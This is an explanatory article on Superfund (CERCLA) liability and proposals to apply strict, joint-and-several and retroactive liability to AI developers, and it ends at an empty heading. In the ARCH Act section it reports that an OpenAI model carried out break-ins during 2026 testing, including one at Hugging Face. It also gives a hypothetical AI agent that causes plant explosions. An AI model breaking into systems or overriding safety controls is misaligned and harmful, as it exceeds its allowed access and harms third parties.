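# Superfund (CERCLA) as a model for AI liability

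## How the Superfund law makes companies pay for old pollution

The Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act of 1980, or CERCLA, is the United States law on cleaning up hazardous waste sites. Most people call it Superfund, after the trust fund that pays for a cleanup when no company can. The Act lets the federal government clean up a contaminated site, or order others to do it, and charge the cost to companies connected to the site. Those companies owe the money even if they took every reasonable precaution, even if others left most of the waste, and even if the dumping ended long before 1980. Some writers and legislators want developers of artificial intelligence (AI) to face liability with one or more of these features.

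### Love Canal and an outgoing Congress

Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, was built on and around a disused chemical dump. In 1978 chemicals were seeping into basements, and the state began moving families out. People reported similar problems in towns as far apart as Toone, Tennessee, and Gray, Maine.

Most of the environmental laws Congress passed in the 1970s addressed future pollution. Permits and disposal rules bind a plant that is still running, but they do little about a dump that closed in 1965. Congress had not yet settled who was responsible for contamination that had already escaped, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Environmental Remediation Under the Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act* (2025). Private lawsuits did not fill this gap. Moffa's *From Comprehensive Liability to Climate Liability* (2023)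 found that people rarely sued over hazardous waste on property before 1980, and most of the reported cases concerned spilled oil.

The Congress of 1979–80 considered more than 20 bills on pollution liability and compensation, and their sponsors disagreed about what to do for victims. The Heritage Foundation's *Superfund Legislation*, a briefing from the autumn of 1980, compared the competing bills. One House bill would have split $750 million between two funds for oil and chemical spills, with compensation for victims in some circumstances. Another would have provided $1.2 billion for abandoned waste sites and nothing for victims. A Senate bill was much broader than either. Congress reached no agreement before the November election, but the outgoing members reached one in the last hours of the session, and President Carter signed the Act on December 11. *The Never Ending Story* (Spence 2002),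 a law review article on the Act's constitutionality, describes the law as hastily made. The bargaining also removed some of the harshest wording, but judges later restored much of its substance.

### One site, from discovery to lawsuit

A hypothetical landfill closed in 1972 after accepting drums of solvent for twenty years from a paint maker, a plating shop and an aircraft-parts factory. A haulage firm chose to take the paint maker's drums there. A warehouse company owns the land today. In 2020, solvent turns up in a nearby town well.

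A state official reports a polluted site to the National Response Center, the federal office that receives reports of chemical releases, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sends people to inspect it. They score the site on the amount and kind of waste, how likely it is to spread through water or air, and how close people live. A high enough score puts the site on the National Priorities List, EPA's register of the worst sites. A badly polluted site far from any town can miss the list because few people would come into contact with it. EPA had completed 55,630 site assessments by the end of September 2025, according to its *Superfund Remedial Annual Accomplishments Metrics Fiscal Year 2025*. The list then held 1,343 sites, and EPA had taken another 459 off it after cleanup. EPA (2026) announced in August that it had removed all or part of eight more.

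If leaking drums are an immediate danger, EPA can remove them at once. When the fund pays for such a short-term "removal", the Act generally limits the work to one year and $2 million. The lasting cleanup, or "remedial action", takes much longer because EPA must study the contamination, compare remedies and hear public comment before choosing one. The Act sets no single cleanup standard, so EPA decides how clean each site must be, using drinking-water limits and other federal or state standards that fit. The fund can pay for remedial action only at a listed site, and only if the state agrees to cover 10 percent of the cost (at least half if the state itself operated the site).

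EPA looks for *potentially responsible parties* to pay for the cleanup. These are people or companies in one of the classes the Act makes liable for a site. EPA usually tries to negotiate first. A company that settles can get a promise that the government will not sue it again over the same matter, along with protection from suits by the other parties. If a company refuses to settle, EPA can order it to clean up the site. The Act sets fines of up to $25,000 a day for disobeying an order, and if the fund has to pay for the work instead, a company without a good excuse may owe punitive damages of up to three times the cost.

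EPA can also clean up with fund money and sue afterwards. Suppose the landfill costs $30 million. The agency may pursue every company involved, or only the aircraft-parts maker because it has the money, and collect the full sum. The aircraft-parts maker can then sue the other responsible companies for *contribution*, to recover what it paid beyond its own share. A judge divides the bill according to "equitable factors", a phrase loose enough to leave most of the decision to the judge. If the plating shop went bankrupt in 1985, nobody can collect its part, which is called an orphan share. The fund may cover it, but Spence reports that industry has complained since the beginning that EPA goes after the richest companies and leaves them to pay for the missing ones.

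### Who is liable, and who escapes

Section 107(a) of the Act, in the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, makes four classes liable:

- the present owner and operator of the site (the warehouse company);
- anyone who owned or operated it when the waste went in (the old landfill operator);
- anyone who arranged for the disposal or treatment of the waste (the paint maker, the plating shop and the aircraft-parts factory);
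- anyone who carried the waste and selected the site (the haulage firm).

The defences are narrow. A company must prove that the release and the damage were caused solely by an act of God, an act of war, or an unrelated third party. If it blames a third party, it must also show that it took due care and guarded against what that party might foreseeably do. A factory that paid a landfill to take its drums has a contract with the landfill, so it can seldom avoid liability by blaming the landfill. A company can buy insurance or get someone else to agree to reimburse it, but it remains liable to the government.

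To hold a company liable under Superfund, the government need only show that waste of the same type as the company's was at a site with a release or a threatened one, according to EPA's *What kind of liability is there for polluters under Superfund?* It does not have to trace the pollution to a particular drum. Congress removed wording about causation from section 107(a) before passing it. In a court opinion in the Alaska Legislature's committee files, the judges assumed that Congress did so knowing that leaking chemicals move and react with one another, and that nobody had the technology to trace them.

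The Act does not cover petroleum, however, and it does not impose liability for releases that a federal permit allows. Congress has also limited the liability of several groups, often after complaints that the law was discouraging useful behaviour. It protected cleanup contractors in 1986, banks that foreclose on polluted land in 1996 and scrap recyclers in 1999. In 2002 it exempted those who had sent a listed site less than 110 gallons of liquid or 200 pounds of solids, and buyers who investigate a property before purchase. The warehouse company would probably escape liability if it bought the land after January 11, 2002, made the required inquiries and took reasonable steps to contain what it found.

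### The vocabulary of liability

*Negligence* liability requires proof that the defendant failed to take reasonable care, so the government would have to show that the paint maker skipped precautions a sensible firm would have taken in 1965. *Strict liability* does not require this proof, so the paint maker pays even though it sealed its drums to the best standard of the day.

*Joint and several liability* lets a claimant collect the whole bill from any one of several responsible parties, so the aircraft-parts maker owes $30 million even though it sent only a third of the drums. A party can avoid paying the whole bill through *apportionment*, which divides the harm so that each party pays only for its own part. If the plating shop's drums lay in a separate pit and contaminated separate soil, the shop could try to prove this and, if it succeeded, pay only for that pit.

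*Retroactive liability* is liability that a new law creates for acts done before the law passed. For example, the haulage firm owes money in the 2020s for trips it made in 1960, before the law existed.

### What the judges supplied

EPA's *Superfund Liability* describes liability under the Act as retroactive, joint and several, and strict, though those words are hard to find in the 1980 text.

The Superfund law defines liability by reference to section 311 of the Clean Water Act, an older provision on spills into water, and courts read that standard as strict. *Superfund at Square One* (1981), an early legal commentary, also concluded that Superfund liability is strict, because the law contains no general defence for a company that was careful.

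An early Senate bill included the phrase "joint and several" liability, but Congress dropped it after industry objected, chiefly on behalf of the companies that had generated the waste. Courts still imposed joint and several liability wherever the harm was indivisible. They interpreted the omission as an instruction to apply common-law principles, the rules that judges develop from case to case.

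CERCLA's wording suggests that liability for cleanup costs is retroactive. Section 107(a) covers people who "owned or operated" a site at the time of disposal, in the past tense. Section 107(f) bars recovery for damage to natural resources where the release and the damage both happened wholly before December 11, 1980, but there is no matching bar for cleanup costs. That difference is hard to explain unless Congress expected companies to be liable for cleaning up earlier pollution, and federal courts have concluded that it did.

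Copying section 107 word for word would not reproduce the Superfund regime, because courts developed much of it over four decades of decisions. A legislature that wanted the same effect in a new field would have to write those rules into the statute or wait for courts to develop them again.

### The trust fund

Liability rules cannot make a company pay if it no longer exists, so the law also created a fund to cover cleanup in those cases. The fund was initially set at $1.6 billion over five years. About $1.38 billion was to come from taxes on oil, certain chemicals and heavy metals, and the rest from the government. In 1986 Congress added a tax of 0.12 percent on corporate income above $2 million.

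These taxes don't depend on fault at a given site, so a chemical company that never polluted anything pays the same rate as one that did. Opponents have long called this unfair and argued that the real polluters already pay through enforcement. Supporters see the taxes as a kind of insurance, in which industries that use hazardous substances cover the costs left by their bankrupt members. The taxes lapsed at the end of 1995, and general taxpayers gradually took over most of the annual funding. The 2021 infrastructure law restored the chemical tax at double the old rates from July 2022 until the end of 2031. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 permanently restored the petroleum tax and raised it from 9.7 to 16.4 cents a barrel, with later adjustments for inflation. Congress has not restored the Superfund tax on corporate income.

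The revived taxes brought in about $1.6 billion in fiscal 2025, based on certified receipts in OMB's *Hazardous Substance Superfund*, a spending schedule from the White House budget office. The fund ended that year with $11.4 billion unspent, according to the White House's *Environmental Protection Agency* (2026), a chapter of the 2027 budget, though about $4.4 billion of that was already committed. Congress has relied on the new income and cut the regular annual appropriation for Superfund by nearly half, to $282.8 million for fiscal 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Environmental Protection Agency FY2026 Appropriations* (2026).

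Enforcement brings in less per year than the taxes do. In fiscal 2025, EPA obtained $714.3 million in new commitments to clean up sites or pay for future work, and recovered another $174.1 million that it had already spent. Over the life of the programme, the total from responsible parties and others who agreed to pay is about $52.5 billion. "Polluter pays" is a fair description of that money, but it fits the taxes more loosely because whole industries pay them.

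### Cleanup money, without compensation for the injured

As a model, Superfund's most important limit is on the kinds of costs it covers. Section 107 covers cleanup, damage to natural resources such as rivers and fisheries, and certain public health studies. A private party who pays for a proper cleanup can also recover that cost. But a family that falls ill from a contaminated town well cannot recover compensation for the illness under Section 107.

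Congress dropped a proposed federal right for people to sue over toxic injuries from the bill as one of the compromises that made passage possible, according to Bloomberg Law's *Superfund Section 301(e) Study Group Report as "Legislative History"* (2014). It instead created a study group of twelve lawyers, three each from four legal organisations that were unlikely to agree. In its 1982 report, the group unanimously advised against a federal right to sue in court and recommended a no-fault compensation scheme administered by the states. Congress largely ignored the report. Injured people still had to prove their cases in state court under state law, as *Superfund at Square One* had observed in 1981. The Act's strict, shared and backward-looking liability therefore determines who pays to clean the ground. Most proposals for AI liability concern harm to people and their property, which Congress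 left out of the Act.

Lawyers have openly borrowed from the Act in other fields. Moffa, for example, proposes a federal climate law with the same three features. Few authors writing about AI mention Superfund. Kevin Frazier does, in a proposal for an AI Superfund, but other proposals, such as Gabriel Weil's case for strict liability, resemble Superfund mostly in how their rules are designed.

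## Liability without fault, and for harm that several companies caused

### The argument for strict liability

*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil 2024) starts from the problem that a company that trains a powerful AI model collects the revenue, while other people bear the risk that, for example, terrorists will use the model to help build a bioweapon. Economists call such a cost a negative externality, and their usual remedy is to charge whoever creates it. Governments can do this for carbon emissions with a tax, because a ton of carbon dioxide does about the same damage whoever emits it. The danger of a particular AI training run is much harder to price in advance. After an accident, though, Weil expects that people could often trace the harm to a specific system and the companies behind it, so a court could make those companies pay for it.

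Weil thinks ordinary care does not remove the risk, because nobody yet knows how to make very capable systems reliably safe. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he imagines a developer that uses state-of-the-art safeguards but releases a model that can still help someone shut down a city's power grid. Such a developer might well win a negligence case. When a driver runs someone over, the court asks whether he was speeding, texting or drunk, not whether he needed such a big car or whether the trip was worth the danger to other people. Weil expects courts to treat AI the same way, asking whether the developer ran the usual tests but not whether it should have released the model at all. According to his *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, the injured person would also have to identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury.

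Weil's solution is to use a category that courts already have, abnormally dangerous activities. Someone who blasts rock with dynamite or keeps a pet tiger pays for the injuries it causes even if he took every precaution. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of American case law that judges often follow, applies the label to an uncommon activity that creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk even when everyone takes reasonable care. Training a frontier model takes enormous computing power, so Weil considers it clearly uncommon. The size of the risk that remains despite reasonable care is more controversial, and he concedes that applying the label to software would be a "substantial doctrinal innovation". Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, thinks courts are unlikely to impose strict liability under current law if they see AI as socially useful, according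 to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026).

This reasoning rests on common-law cases and the economics of accidents, not on Superfund. For disasters too large for any company to pay for, Weil adds punitive damages and compulsory insurance. Superfund imposes strict liability by statute. Because Congress made everyone in the four classes liable, a court can hold a metal-plating shop liable without first deciding that plating is abnormally dangerous. A legislature could do the same for AI, which would remove the need to show that the activity is abnormally dangerous, the hardest step to establish in court.

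Following industry standards is not a defence under Superfund. The closest defence covers releases that a federal permit allows. Some AI proposals are more generous to developers. An early version of SB 813, a 2025 California bill, offered developers a defence against injury claims if a private standards body had certified them. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, suggested in a 2024 letter that a developer should share liability for a catastrophe if its safety plan fell short of best practice and this contributed to the harm. Weil objects that the letter described best practices in AI safety as a subject of original research. A company could meet the current standard and still release something very dangerous.

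### The argument for negligence

Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), argues that strict liability makes a developer pay for all the harm its model does, although the developer receives only part of the benefit. For example, a chatbot's answer about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine helps most people who ask, but a few could use it to hurt themselves. If the developer must pay whenever that happens, it has reason to make the model refuse far too often. Under negligence, the developer pays only if giving the answer was unjustified.

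Weil would address outside benefits with grants, tax credits and prizes. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy does not change a developer's decision about whether its chatbot should give a particular answer. The developer receives the grant whether or not the chatbot discusses medicine, but faces the lawsuit only if it does. To fix this, a subsidy would have to reward particular capabilities in particular circumstances, and legislatures are unlikely to manage that.

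This objection is stronger for AI than for hazardous waste, since dumping solvent brings few benefits to strangers. But even under Superfund, Congress protected scrap recyclers from liability because the law was discouraging useful work.

One way to limit the damage is to apply strict liability only to abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens. Ramakrishnan doubts that courts could decide which capabilities qualify. The ability to attack a power grid autonomously may qualify, but the ability to find flaws in complicated code is useful to both attackers and defenders. He thinks a court would have to weigh risks against benefits, as courts already do under negligence law. Dangerous capabilities may also stop meeting the "uncommon activity" test as more companies build models that have them.

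He also rejects the claim that negligence law cannot apply to the decision to release a model. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to take. A court could reason the same way about a model. Ramakrishnan would also let a jury infer negligence from certain malfunctions alone, such as a chatbot encouraging a child to commit suicide. This would give injured people much of the help with proof that Weil wants from strict liability, but only where the model has clearly malfunctioned.

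Liability can also discourage a company from investigating its own product, because a worrying test result may become evidence against it. Ramakrishnan thinks this is a problem with any tort rule and that strict liability makes it worse. A developer can keep a model on its own servers and log how people use it, or it can publish the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, for anyone to download. The victim of a cyberattack will have more trouble proving which model the attacker used if that model's weights are public. This gives the developer a reason to publish the weights, the riskier choice, under both strict liability and negligence, but under negligence a court can also hold a careless choice of release against it.

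Superfund weakens this incentive to keep poor records, because the government does not have to trace the pollution to a particular drum. Many lawyers dislike the rule. *Time for Another Superfund Rant*, published on JD Supra, accepts strict liability but objects to making a company pay when nobody has shown that its waste caused any of the cleanup costs. An equivalent rule for AI might make every developer whose model an attacker used liable for the attack, whether or not that model helped. Weil does not propose this. Under his proposal, the victim would not have to prove fault but would still have to show that the developer's system caused the harm.

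Strict liability also gives a company little reason to prefer the smaller of two disasters if either would bankrupt it. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with assets of less than $1 trillion and two ways to release a model. One has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, and the other is more profitable but has a 1 percent chance of causing $5 trillion. Under strict liability, the company loses everything in either disaster, so it has reason to choose the more profitable release. Under negligence, the safer release gives it a better chance of persuading a jury that it was careful. He concludes that no liability rule is enough by itself, and that government or independent experts need to check how developers handle risks before anyone is hurt.

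### Dividing a shared harm

The waste at the Chem-Dyne treatment site in Hamilton, Ohio, came from 289 companies that had generated or hauled it. The federal government sued 24 defendants, who asked the judge to rule out joint and several liability before trial. He refused in *United States v. Chem-Dyne* (1983), using a common-law test that other courts then adopted. Under this test, a company that wants apportionment must prove that there is a reasonable basis for dividing the harm. A company's share of the waste by volume may not reflect its share of the harm, because a small amount of a very toxic chemical can do more damage than a large amount of a mild one, and some chemicals travel further through soil. Few defendants passed the test over the next 25 years.

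Two railway companies did so in *Burlington Northern v. United States* (2009). They had leased a piece of land in Arvin, California, to a farm-chemical distributor that already operated on the plot next door. The distributor spilled pesticides and weedkiller for years and then went out of business. The trial judge calculated the railways' share from three numbers. Their land made up 19 percent of the site. The distributor had leased it for 13 years, about 45 percent of the time it operated there. Only two of the three main chemicals had leaked from the railways' land in amounts that mattered, and those two accounted for about two-thirds of the contamination that needed cleaning up. He multiplied the three:

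0.19 × 0.45 × 0.66 ≈ 0.056

He rounded this up to 6 percent, then added a 50 percent margin for error, which brought it to 9 percent. The Supreme Court accepted the result by eight votes to one. Justice Ginsburg dissented. The railways had never proposed this calculation, and she wanted to send the case back so that both sides could argue about it. The decision left the public with most of the cost, because the distributor had no money.

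The same method works badly for AI. Suppose an AI agent that controls valves at several chemical plants causes explosions that destroy $2 billion of property. One company built the base model. A second company fine-tuned it (trained it further) for industrial work, which also taught it to ignore certain pressure alarms. A third company deployed the agent and disconnected the manual override.

| Measure at Arvin | Railways' share | Possible AI counterpart | Can a court measure it? |
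|---|---|---|---|
| Land area | 19% | Computing power used in training | Yes, but it has little to do with who made the mistake |
| Years of operation | 45% | Months in control of the system | Yes, with the same weakness |
| Chemicals that needed cleanup | About two-thirds | Capabilities that led to the explosions | No, because there is no agreed unit |

If the base model took 10²⁶ computing operations to train and the fine-tuning took 10²³, the second company did about 0.1 percent of the computation. If it also had control for three of the 24 months, its share after two of the three steps is 0.0125 percent. It would owe at most $250,000 of the $2 billion, although it taught the agent to ignore the alarms. The third company did no training, so it would owe nothing.

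Better numbers would not solve the problem of dividing the harm in the chemical-plant case. Most of the pollution at the Arvin site would have occurred even without the railways' land, but the explosions might not have happened at all if the base model had not existed, the fine-tuning had been sound or the override had been in place. A court using the *Chem-Dyne* test would probably call this harm indivisible and let the victims collect the full $2 billion from any of the three companies that was liable.

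Each company's share of responsibility is easier to measure in climate law. New York and Vermont charge large polluters in proportion to their share of greenhouse gas emissions, according to *Examining State Climate Superfund Legislation* (2025). In *Building an AI Superfund*, published by Tech Policy Press, Kevin Frazier borrows from these laws and suggests billing AI developers for some of the public money spent on recovering from cyberattacks. He admits it is a big assumption that anyone could trace a meaningful fraction of those attacks to advances in AI.

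### The ARCH Act

The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, combines strict liability with joint and several liability. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, published it in July 2026 as a model bill for state legislatures. The bill declares the development, training and release of frontier models abnormally dangerous, so a victim would not have to persuade a judge of this. Compliance with industry practice would not be a defense.

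The bill covers only catastrophes. At least one of these things must happen:

- 100 or more people die;
- 500 or more people suffer substantial injury or illness;
- critical infrastructure suffers significant disruption;
- property damage exceeds $1 billion within 12 months.

Deaths and injuries can come from a single event or add up over 12 months across one developer's models.

The bill would make frontier developers in the "chain of development" liable. These are companies that have carried out a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations, control a frontier model, and helped to create the capabilities or the setup that led to the harm. They might have built the base model, fine-tuned it or released its weights (for which they would remain liable for five years). Victims could collect full damages from any one of them. That company could then claim contribution from the others, and the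 court would consider how far each developer's work on the model's capabilities caused the harm, how far each contributed to the configuration in which the model was running, and how close each one's actions were to the harm in time and function. The bill doesn't specify how to measure or weigh these factors, so a judge would have about as much freedom as under Superfund's "equitable factors".

The ARCH Act makes far fewer kinds of parties pay than Superfund does, which can charge even a landowner that never handled waste. The act exempts independent deployers, cloud providers, distributors, toolmakers, universities and end users. It also seems to exclude smaller fine-tuners, because it defines the chain as a sequence of frontier developers. In the chemical-plant example, the base-model company might therefore owe the full $2 billion and have nobody in the chain to claim contribution from.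 Victims could still sue the other two companies under existing law, but they would usually have to prove negligence or a defect.

The bill would cancel contracts that make other companies reimburse a frontier developer for this liability, whereas Superfund allows such agreements. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) justifies this on the grounds that big developers use contracts to push liability onto smaller companies that cannot test or repair the model. Canceling these contracts would protect small companies, but a deployer that disconnects an override would have less to fear than the developer that supplied the model.

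In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, Keith Porcaro (2026) suggests considering joint and several liability for the company that hosts a model and the person or company using it. His main example is a series of break-ins that an OpenAI model carried out during testing in 2026. OpenAI took nearly a week to realise that it was responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face, an AI company. But Porcaro acknowledges that courts have traditionally reserved strict liability for ultrahazardous activities to cases of physical harm, and these break-ins exposed data.

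Another proposal, described in Oxford Law Blogs (2025), would tie each frontier developer's liability to that of its peers, even if they had no part in the same accident. This would give rivals a reason to monitor one another and share safety research.

### How jurors divide the blame

Even with a clear rule, someone has to decide who was at fault and by how much. In American negligence cases, a jury often decides. To test how people do this, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors online. Each read about two of four incidents: a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and a deletion of business data. They divided the blame by percentage among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the user and the AI system itself. The researchers then told them that an AI system cannot bear legal fault and asked them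 to divide the blame again among the other three.

Of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks for both accidents, 69 (36 percent) had put some blame on the AI. In 71 of the 97 judgments that blamed the AI, at least some of its blame moved to the victim or the user in the second round. Some of this shift was unavoidable, because the remaining percentages have to grow when one party is removed. After adjusting for that, Nguyen and colleagues still found extra blame on the victim or user in 26 of 95 judgments. This matters because a victim with more blame usually recovers less, and a user is less likely than a company to be able to pay.

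Joint and several liability would help with the second problem, since the victim could collect the user's share from the company. The experiment found little sign that it would also tempt jurors to invent a little fault for a rich company so that the victim gets paid. In a third round, one group learned that a deployer with even 1 percent of the blame could have to pay the user's share too. In 58 of that group's 68 judgments, participants had given the deployer no blame before learning the rule, and they then added some in only two of those. Across the four rules the experiment tested with a sharp threshold of this kind, learning the rule made a judgment 3.9 percentage points more likely to end up on the side of the threshold that favoured the victim (95 percent confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6).

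Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for companies and users that deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care. Plaintiffs would still have to prove negligence, so the proposal adopts Superfund's joint and several liability but not its liability without fault. Pollution law has a precedent. Nevada and Oregon generally make each negligent defendant pay only its own share, but both allow joint and several liability for hazardous waste. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products released from December 9, 2026, treats AI software as a product and also allows joint and several liability.

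The experiment treated the developer and the deployer as one company, on the assumption that the two would settle their shares of liability by contract. This leaves untested how jurors would divide blame between a base-model developer and a fine-tuner, a gap that matters for the ARCH Act.

### What the disputes cost

Joint and several liability helps whoever is owed the money, but it gives the companies that pay a reason to sue one another and their insurers. *Superfund and Transaction Costs* (1992), a study by Jan Acton and Lloyd Dixon of the RAND research institute, found that 88 percent of the studied insurers' spending on Superfund claims went to lawyers, disputes and other transaction costs. Much of this was spent on disputes with policyholders over whether old policies covered the cleanup. Very large industrial firms spent 21 percent on transaction costs, so most of their money went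 to the cleanup.

Defenders of the law reply that settlements and exemptions have since reduced these costs. Amendments in 1986 encouraged EPA to settle early with companies that had sent only a little waste, and a settlement protects them from contribution suits. The 2002 exemption freed many of the smallest contributors from liability. Both changes make it harder for a large company to sue hundreds of small businesses, but they do less to reduce disputes between that company and its insurer.

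The ARCH Act would avoid large numbers of small defendants from the start, but it could still lead to long, expensive cases between two or three large developers, because they would have no agreed way to measure what each owed.

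## Liability for acts done before the law was passed

A developer sued under the ARCH Act might also argue that it released its model before the state adopted the law. The bill does not mention models already released, so a judge would have to decide whether it covers them. Companies have made similar arguments against Superfund since the early 1980s and have almost always lost.

### Three routes to liability for a 2024 release

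Suppose a company published a model's weights in 2024 and cannot take them back. In 2028 a criminal gang uses the model to shut down a city's water pumps, and the repairs cost $400 million.

In 2030 the legislature passes a law that makes developers pay for the damage from such attacks, including the one in 2028. The release and the damage both came before the law, so the company could not have changed its behaviour in response.

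If the legislature had acted in 2027 instead, the release would still have been in the past, but the attack would not have happened yet. Courts have described Superfund as addressing later harm from earlier acts. In *United States v. Monsanto* (1988), a case about a chemical waste site near Columbia, South Carolina, a federal appeals court treated the companies' liability as an obligation to deal with the effects their old waste was having after 1980. A landfill owner who read the Act in 1981 could still dig up its drums before they leaked. The developer cannot recall published weights, although it could have withdrawn the model when the law passed if it had kept it on its own servers.

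A developer could also become liable without any new statute, because a court that changes the common law normally applies the new rule to the case in front of it. If the city sued in 2029 and the state's highest court declared two years later that publishing such a model is an abnormally dangerous activity, the court would normally hold the developer to that rule. In *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), California's Supreme Court introduced strict liability for defective products in that state and made the manufacturer pay for an injury caused by a power tool sold in 1955. Weil proposes that courts make this kind of change for AI, so a developer could owe damages for a 2024 release even if every legislature promised to regulate only future models.

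Superfund goes further in some ways than *Monsanto* describes. In 1971 NEPACCO, a Missouri chemical maker, disposed of about 85 drums of waste in a trench on a farm. The government began spending money on the site before Congress passed the Act, and in 1986 a federal appeals court let it recover those earlier costs too.

### Why the courts have allowed it

The Constitution forbids *ex post facto* laws, which punish people for acts that were legal when they did them. The Supreme Court decided long ago that this ban covers only criminal law. The courts that heard the first challenges to Superfund held that the ban did not protect the companies, because the Act makes a company pay for a cleanup, which is a civil debt.

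This reasoning gives less support to AI proposals that include punitive damages. In *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994), the Supreme Court warned that punitive damages for past conduct would raise a serious constitutional question. Weil's proposal relies on them, so a retroactive version would be easier to challenge on constitutional grounds than Superfund.

Civil laws must still satisfy the guarantee of due process, which protects people from arbitrary treatment by the government. The test for economic laws is lenient. In *Usery v. Turner Elkhorn Mining* (1976), the Supreme Court let Congress require coal companies to compensate miners with black lung disease who had left the industry before the law passed. The Court required only that Congress have a legitimate purpose and choose a rational way to pursue it.

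In *Landgraf*, the Court added a rule that judges, when reading a statute, presume it does not attach new consequences to past events unless Congress has made clear that it should. Barbara Landgraf had suffered sexual harassment at work, and Congress allowed damages for such cases while her appeal was pending. The Court refused to apply the new law to her case.

Two years later, a federal judge in Alabama applied this rule to Superfund. He refused to approve a settlement between the chemical company Olin and the government because he thought Congress had never clearly made the Act retroactive. An appeals court reversed him in 1997.

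The most serious threat to CERCLA's retroactive liability came from *Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel*, a case about coal miners' health care. Eastern Enterprises had left the mining business by 1966, but a 1992 law, the Coal Act, made it pay for the health care of more than 1,000 of its former workers, at an estimated cost of $50 million to $100 million. Six federal appeals courts had upheld the Coal Act against similar challenges (Danahy, 2000, *CERCLA Retroactive Liability in the Aftermath of Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel*), but in 1998 the Supreme Court ruled for the company, five to four.

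Four of the five justices in the majority held that the government had taken the company's property without compensation. The fifth, Justice Kennedy, rejected that theory and found a violation of due process. The four dissenters agreed with him that due process was the right test, but thought the Coal Act passed it. Spence nonetheless finds a shared test in the majority's opinions, which is whether the company could have anticipated the liability and whether the amount was in proportion to its connection with the problem. Eastern prevailed on both points because the industry promised lifetime benefits only after the company had left.

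Lower courts have mostly distinguished Superfund on the ground that it charges companies for a problem they helped to create. One court applied this reasoning to dry cleaners whose solvents had contaminated a site. Alcan, an aluminium company, had a more sympathetic case because it had sent an oily liquid that was 95 percent water to a disposal plant that New York State had licensed and recommended. Alcan's lawyer, Salibra (1999), argued in *Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel and the Retroactive Application of CERCLA* that the company had paid a fair price for proper disposal and could not have foreseen a bill for other people's waste. The trial court ruled against Alcan, noting that the company's bill of about $5 million was far less than Eastern's and that Alcan had itself done something linked to the pollution. Alcan lost its appeal in 2003.

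Danahy concludes that *Eastern Enterprises* gives companies little help in challenging Superfund's retroactive liability, and later cases support this. But the Supreme Court has never ruled on that liability, and in *Eastern Enterprises* it held the Coal Act unconstitutional as applied to one company, even though lower courts had repeatedly upheld the Act.

Under the test Spence describes, the developer of the 2024 model would struggle to show that it could not have anticipated liability. By 2024 Weil had published his proposal, and Anthropic was telling California legislators when a developer should share the blame for a catastrophe. The developer would have a better argument that its liability was disproportionate. If it owed the whole $2 billion for the chemical-plant explosions after somebody else disconnected the override, it could argue that the bill far exceeded its part in the accident.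 A retroactive AI law would therefore be safer with proportional shares than with joint and several liability.

### Old chemicals on a new list

EPA can also extend Superfund liability to past conduct without a new statute, by adding to the Act's list of "hazardous substances". In 2024 it added PFOA and PFOS, two long-lasting chemicals that manufacturers had used for decades in products such as non-stick coatings and firefighting foam. The main American producers had stopped making them by 2015. An airport whose fire crews sprayed the foam in the 1990s can now be liable for cleanup costs, even if it broke no rule at the time.

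EPA announced that it did not intend to pursue public airports, fire departments, water utilities or farmers over these chemicals. Its policy does not stop a manufacturer from suing those parties for contribution.

Business groups challenged the listing, and on August 18, 2026, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld it unanimously. According to the law blog Gravel2Gavel, the court rejected objections to EPA's reading of the Act, its public consultation, its analysis of costs and benefits, and its decision to go ahead despite uncertainty about future cleanup costs. These objections concerned how EPA made its decision, so rejecting them does not affect the constitutional argument about liability for past conduct.

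A legislature could write an AI law in the same way, by making developers liable for harm from a list of "dangerous capabilities" and letting an agency add to the list as people discover new ones. A developer might then owe money for a capability that nobody considered dangerous when it released the model. But the developer would have known that the list could grow, which would weaken any claim that it had no notice.

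### The AI LEAD Act

In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act* (S. 2937), which would expressly apply to acts done before it became law. The bill would let people, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General sue AI developers in federal court over defective designs, missing warnings and broken promises about a product.

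Section 501 applies the law to any suit that begins on or after the day of enactment, even if the conduct and the harm both came earlier. If Congress passed the bill in 2030, the state's attorney general could use it against the developer of the 2024 model for the 2028 attack. The wording is explicit, so a judge would not have to infer Congress's intent, as the courts did in *Olin*. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it passes first.

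The change might be modest for many developers, because injured people can already bring product liability claims under state law. Companies that deploy AI have more reason to worry. Under the bill, a court would normally dismiss a deployer that had not substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it. But if the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the deployer owes what the developer would have owed. The deployer can then seek reimbursement from the developer, but would recover little if the developer is bankrupt.

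Combined with section 501, this rule resembles Superfund's treatment of orphan shares. A clinic that used an unmodified chatbot in 2024 could have to pay years later for a defect in the chatbot's design because the developer no longer exists. The clinic would have a better argument from *Eastern Enterprises* than the developer would, since it neither designed the chatbot nor had much reason to expect liability.

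### Frazier's AI Superfund and the climate laws

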